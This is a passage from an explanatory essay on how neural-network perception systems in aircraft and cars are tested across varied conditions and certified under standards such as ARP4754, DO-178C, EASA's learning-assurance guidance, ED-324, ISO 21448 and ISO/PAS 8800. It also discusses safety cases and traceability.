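Failures also help to set the boundaries of safe use. Herd and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer could exclude fog at dawn and dusk, or collect more data in those conditions first. They class this as a case where performance looks adequate but the evidence is thin, a description that fits 5 detections in 22 poorly. Exclusion seems the better choice until the detector improves, but it works only if the vehicle can reliably recognise fog and safely stop or hand over control.

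To find the cause of a failure, a tester compares runs that differ in one respect, so it doesn't matter how often the condition occurs in real use. The TaxiNet team didn't need an operational model to show that shadows disrupted the network. Knowing the cause can also suggest other conditions to test. An engineer who learns that the aircraft's own shadow is a problem would think to test the shadows of hangars and other aircraft.

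How often a condition occurs in use matters when engineers decide what to repair first. A condition that causes failure 40% of the time but occurs in one use in 10,000 adds 4 × 10⁻⁵ to the failure probability. One that causes failure only 1% of the time but occurs in a tenth of uses adds 10⁻³, or 25 times as much, and should usually be repaired first if the failures are equally serious. Searching only for the highest failure rate would put them in the wrong order. In data from large IBM systems, many faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Littlewood and Strigini put the share of such faults at about a third, and Zhao and colleagues at over 60%. Repairing them one by one would have made little difference to users.

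## What aviation and road-vehicle standards ask of such tests

A manufacturer that has tested a network under varied conditions still has to show that the aircraft or car using it is safe enough. Standards and regulators' guidance describe the evidence to present. Varied-context tests supply some of that evidence. How much more the manufacturer needs depends largely on what happens when the network fails.

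### From a hazard to a limit and a level

Aircraft engineers start with functions rather than components. In a functional hazard analysis, they list the aircraft's functions, work out how each could fail and rate the consequences. The usual procedure comes from ARP4761 and ARP4754, two documents from the engineering body SAE International. SAE International's *ARP4754B Clarification Notice* (2026) adds advice on applying ARP4754B, the current edition of ARP4754.

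Durand and colleagues apply the procedure to an autonomous landing.

| Severity of the failure | Assurance level | Usual limit per flight hour | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | A | 10⁻⁹ | The aircraft loses its heading |
| Hazardous | B | 10⁻⁷ | The system reports a wrong latitude |
| Major | C | 10⁻⁵ | The system does not detect the runway |

Level D is for minor failures. The limits in the paper's own example are per approach. The limit chosen for the runway was 10⁻⁴, and the detector failed to meet it by a wide margin.

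The severity rating therefore sets both a limit on how often the function may fail and an assurance level, which determines how rigorous the development must be. Level A software needs more tests and independent checks than level D software. For conventional software, engineers rely mainly on the assurance level. They don't normally estimate a failure probability for a program, because programs don't wear out as hardware does. Instead, they try to keep mistakes out by controlling how people write and check the code.

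### Why a network has no lines to trace

The main standard for airborne software, DO-178C, requires engineers to link each requirement to the lines of code that implement it, the tests of those lines and the test results. Reviewers can also follow these links backwards to spot code that implements no requirement.

Suppose a landing system must reject any detected runway wider than 80 metres. One comparison in the program does this, and tests at 79 and 81 metres check it. If a reviewer reading the code finds a line that rejects every runway at night, and no requirement mentions night, they have found a fault without running a test.

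In a neural network, the requirement to detect a runway from 2 miles away can't be traced to particular lines of code. According to Durand and colleagues, this is because different inputs activate different subsets of millions of parameters, their values come from training examples rather than from physics, and nobody can identify a requirement in the intermediate layers. A developer can trace the code that multiplies the weights, but that code isn't specific to detecting runways and would also run a network that detects cats.

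Since the weights come from training examples, regulators have turned their attention to the data and the training.

### What EASA asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) uses an approach it calls learning assurance, which extends control of the development process to data collection and model training. Its March 2024 concept paper lists objectives for developers and possible ways to meet them. The paper is guidance rather than law, and it covers only models that stop learning before approval.

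The developer starts by defining the conditions in which the whole system will operate, then defines a more detailed operational design domain for the network. This domain adds conditions that matter only to the sensor, such as brightness, contrast and camera blur from vibration. The range of one of these context variables may depend on another, and experts have to review the variables, their ranges and these dependencies.

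EASA then asks whether the data are complete and representative. One way to check completeness is to divide the operational design domain into cells and count the data points in each. Representative data also match the proportions found in operation. The invented pedestrian test had 100 scenes in each of its four cells, so it was complete for those conditions. It was not representative of the commuter's driving, in which 90% of pedestrians appeared in noon-like light. Deliberately varying the context tends to produce data that are complete but not representative.

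EASA acknowledges that assessing completeness is hard and usually takes extensive expert judgement. For images, it says a short list of variables may be too shallow, because nobody can list every background.

Varied-context tests are most directly relevant to two further objectives. Under the first, the developer has to check that the model stays stable across the whole operational design domain when its inputs fluctuate, for example from sensor noise. Under the second, the developer has to test the model in adverse conditions such as snow and fog, on inputs from outside the domain, and on inputs chosen to mislead it. EASA considers formal methods promising for this but notes that they seem limited to local evaluations. The haze proofs were also local, since each covered one image.

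The developer repeats the stability and robustness tests after converting the model to run on the aircraft's computer. EASA also says test data should ideally be real, supplemented with synthetic data where appropriate, for instance at or beyond the limits of safe flight. A map of failures made entirely in a simulator would therefore not be enough for most systems.

Another objective is harder to meet. EASA wants a bound on the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's error rate in development and in use. One formula in the concept paper is

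gap < √{[d ln(2n/d) + ln(1/δ)] / n},

where n is the number of training examples, δ is the chance that the bound is wrong, and d is the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible the type of model is. With d and n both at one million and δ at 5%, the formula allows a gap of 83 percentage points. Ten billion training images would still leave 3 points. EASA accepts that such bounds are often too loose for large networks and suggests using a large test set instead. With 10,000 independent test images, a standard bound gives a gap of about 1.4 points, whatever the size of the network. But this requires images drawn at random from the conditions of use, and images that a tester chose in order to find failures do not qualify.

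### Filling every cell

EASA's paper does not say how small the cells should be. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems*, read the guidance as requiring complete coverage. They point out that no standard method exists for demonstrating it, and they propose one.

1. Combine variables that describe similar conditions, such as the type and intensity of rain, if this doesn't hide a difference that matters for safety.
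2. Work out which variables depend on each other.
3. Remove combinations that are physically impossible or not critical to safety, and keep the doubtful ones.
4. Divide each remaining variable into intervals, with the size depending on how critical the variable is.
5. List the cells that contain no test, run tests there, and repeat until every cell has at least one.

They tried this on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. Its five variables include the difference in altitude and the time until the aircraft are closest. Dividing the variables into 100, 32, 32, 60 and 9 intervals gives about 55 million cells. The team's 1.97 million data points could fill at most 3.6% of them.

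The case study used a coarser grid, with a single interval for the other aircraft's vertical speed and another for the system's previous advice. This grid has 192,000 cells, and excluding irrelevant combinations reduced the number by about 60%. But tests could fill every cell even if the other aircraft never climbed or never descended. Full coverage therefore means little unless the developer also justifies the size of the cells.

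Stefani and colleagues note that a test in every cell does not guarantee correct behaviour. As with covering arrays, one test per cell can miss a failure by chance.

### Draft rules in Europe, single projects in the United States

EASA is turning its guidance into rules. In November 2025 it published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which it describes as a set of detailed specifications in response to the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) describes the notice as the first part of a two-stage proposal. EASA (2026) released a new version of the concept paper in June 2026 and took comments on it until August. This version adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and operations with no human present. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities that September, EASA (2026) still described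 both documents as proposals.

An industry standard, ARP6983 (ED-324 in Europe), is also late. SAE and its European counterpart EUROCAE set up a joint committee to write it in 2019. The committee's presentation, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), gave a publication target of June 2026 and mentioned about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. The committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, now lists the document as a draft due on 31 December 2026, with a meeting planned for 7 December.

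The first edition will cover only supervised learning (training on labelled examples) that ends before deployment, and only functions up to level C. This would include the runway detector but exclude a network whose failure could make the aircraft lose its heading. The excluded levels, A and B, are also the ones with limits of 10⁻⁷ and below, which are far too low to verify by testing alone.

The US regulator, the FAA, has instead worked project by project. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) describes its policy at a time when ED-324 was expected in mid-2026. The FAA's 2024 roadmap favours applying existing certification procedures where they work, starting with low-risk uses, and using models that do not change after deployment. Where existing procedures don't fit, the applicant and the FAA use an "issue paper" to agree on the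 evidence needed for that project.

Their main example is a small network from Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works. It recommends cruising altitudes to pilots, who decide whether to follow the advice. Collins described the network's operational design domain, training data and test results, and the FAA approved an issue paper on how to demonstrate compliance. This is a useful precedent for level D but a much easier case than a camera-based network. The Collins network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave the testers an oracle for any input they chose.

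### Triggering conditions on the road

Road-vehicle standards describe context variables in different terms. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions such as a broken sensor or a programming error. But a camera and its software can work as designed and still miss a white trailer against a bright sky. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality".

ISO 21448 separates a weakness in the system (a functional insufficiency) from the circumstance that exposes it (a triggering condition). The insufficiency can be in the specification or the performance. A triggering condition is a specific condition in a driving scenario that sets off a reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. For example, a pedestrian classifier's insufficiency might be that it needs strong contrast to recognise a small figure. Dusk, with a pedestrian 40 metres away, would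 then be the triggering condition, and failure to brake would be the hazardous behaviour.

The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them. Developers try to reduce both known and unknown hazardous scenarios, and varying the context helps with both. For a known trigger, the tester measures how often it causes a failure, the engineers change the system or restrict its use, and the tester repeats the test. Trying new combinations can also reveal unknown hazards, as when SeFaR's search added lighting to the expert's list.

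Developers cannot tell from this kind of search how much unknown risk remains. To estimate it, they also need evidence from driving that they did not plan around suspected triggers, and enough of it to meet a target they have set and justified. ISO 21448 does not prescribe one failure rate for every perception component.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adapts this work to AI components. ISO can issue a PAS, or publicly available specification, faster than a full standard and with less extensive agreement. This one covers how to derive safety requirements for the AI component, manage its data, analyse its errors, test it and monitor it in use. In the dusk example, a developer following ISO 21448 asks whether dusk triggers missed pedestrians. Under ISO/PAS 8800, the developer also asks about the data, for example whether anyone specified how many dusk images the training set needed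 and whether the finished set had that many. ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for an assurance argument that connects all this evidence.

### One claim in a safety case

Such an argument is usually part of a safety case, which uses evidence and structured reasoning to argue that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated environment. The main claim, for example that a car is safe to sell, depends on narrower claims, and each of those must be supported by either evidence or still narrower claims.

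Suppose either the invented pedestrian classifier or a radar can make a car brake. The manufacturer restricts the classifier to full daylight and distances up to 40 metres, and the safety case includes the claim that it misses fewer than 6 in 100 pedestrians within those limits. The table lists what must be true for this claim to support the car's safety.

| What has to be true | What context variation contributes | What else the manufacturer needs |
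|---|---|---|
| A limit of 6 in 100 is strict enough | Conditions in which both the classifier and the radar fail | A hazard analysis and tests of the whole braking system |
| The list of conditions is adequate | Failures that reveal missing conditions | Expert review, accident records and ordinary road driving |
| The classifier stays within the limit | A miss rate for each condition | An operational model and enough independent tests |
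| The test images resemble real ones | Failures and passes to repeat on a track | Real images from the car's own camera |
| The car stops relying on the classifier at dusk | The results that justify the restriction | Tests of the light sensor and of the switch to another system |
| The tested network is the one in the car | The same tests on the car's computer | Version records and new tests after each update |

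In the earlier test, the classifier missed 5 of 200 pedestrians at noon, or 2.5%. Even if all the tests were independent, this result would only show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 5.2%, which is enough to support the claim of 6 in 100 but not a claim of 3 in 100. The tests also covered only noon and two distances, so to support a claim about all full daylight, the manufacturer would have to add mornings, low sun and the distances in between.

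*Verification of the learned model*, guidance from the University of York's Centre for Assuring Autonomy, is relevant to the rows about testing. It calls for evidence about every defined operating scenario, either from tests or from analysis of the model itself. Tests can use the real system, a simulator or both. The test data must cover the scenarios adequately and must not overlap with the learning data. The guidance also warns that any method depends on assumptions about the environment, which are hard to specify and verify. In the table, the operational model and the simulator's realism are such assumptions.

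In 2021, York researchers, including Paterson from the haze study, set out AMLAS, a fuller procedure for building a safety argument for a learned component in stages. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the committee writing ED-324 drew on AMLAS.

### Can good performance make up for missing traceability?

Durand and colleagues argue for judging a network by its measured performance, without examining its internals, because designs change too quickly for regulators to certify each one. They would require strict records of the network's design, its weights, and the images used for certification, which they think are enough to rebuild and verify the model. Developers would still follow the software process for the assigned assurance level, but they would not have to explain what individual weights do.

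In its concept paper, EASA asks developers to trace every data set to its source, make each processing step reproducible and document the training. The paper also includes objectives for explaining the model's outputs. By contrast, Bezzecchi and colleagues report the FAA's concern that ED-324 emphasises the development process over evaluation of the finished model. But they also say that, in its roadmap, the FAA expects developers to show that AI decisions are traceable to requirements.

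The committee's presentation calls ED-324 "performance-based", but it also says that a deployed model is software and must be "either correct and qualified" or "incorrect and not qualified". A detector that misses one runway in 10,000 but stays within its allowed error rate is hard to place in either group.

Part of the disagreement is about what traceability is for. It shows that software does everything its requirements call for and nothing else. Tests can show much of the required behavior of a network, one condition at a time, but they are a poor way to rule out other behavior. A reviewer can find a stray line about night landings by reading a program, but a tester will discover that a network has learned to ignore runways at night only by trying night images. Good records of the training data make testers more likely to try them, because the records show which conditions are missing.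 That is a strong reason to keep EASA's data requirements even if performance is the main evidence.

The comparison with hardware that Durand and colleagues rely on also has a weakness. Two altimeters of the same model usually wear out at different times, but two copies of a network make the same mistake on the same image. One bank of fog could therefore make the detector fail on every aircraft approaching an airport that morning. A failure probability per approach does not show this clustering.

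At level C, these objections seem manageable if other systems also guide the aircraft and the developer can collect tens of thousands of independent tests. At levels A and B, performance evidence cannot reach the required limits, and there are no traceable lines of code to use as evidence instead. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee has no agreed guidance for those levels and that EASA will not initially accept networks there.
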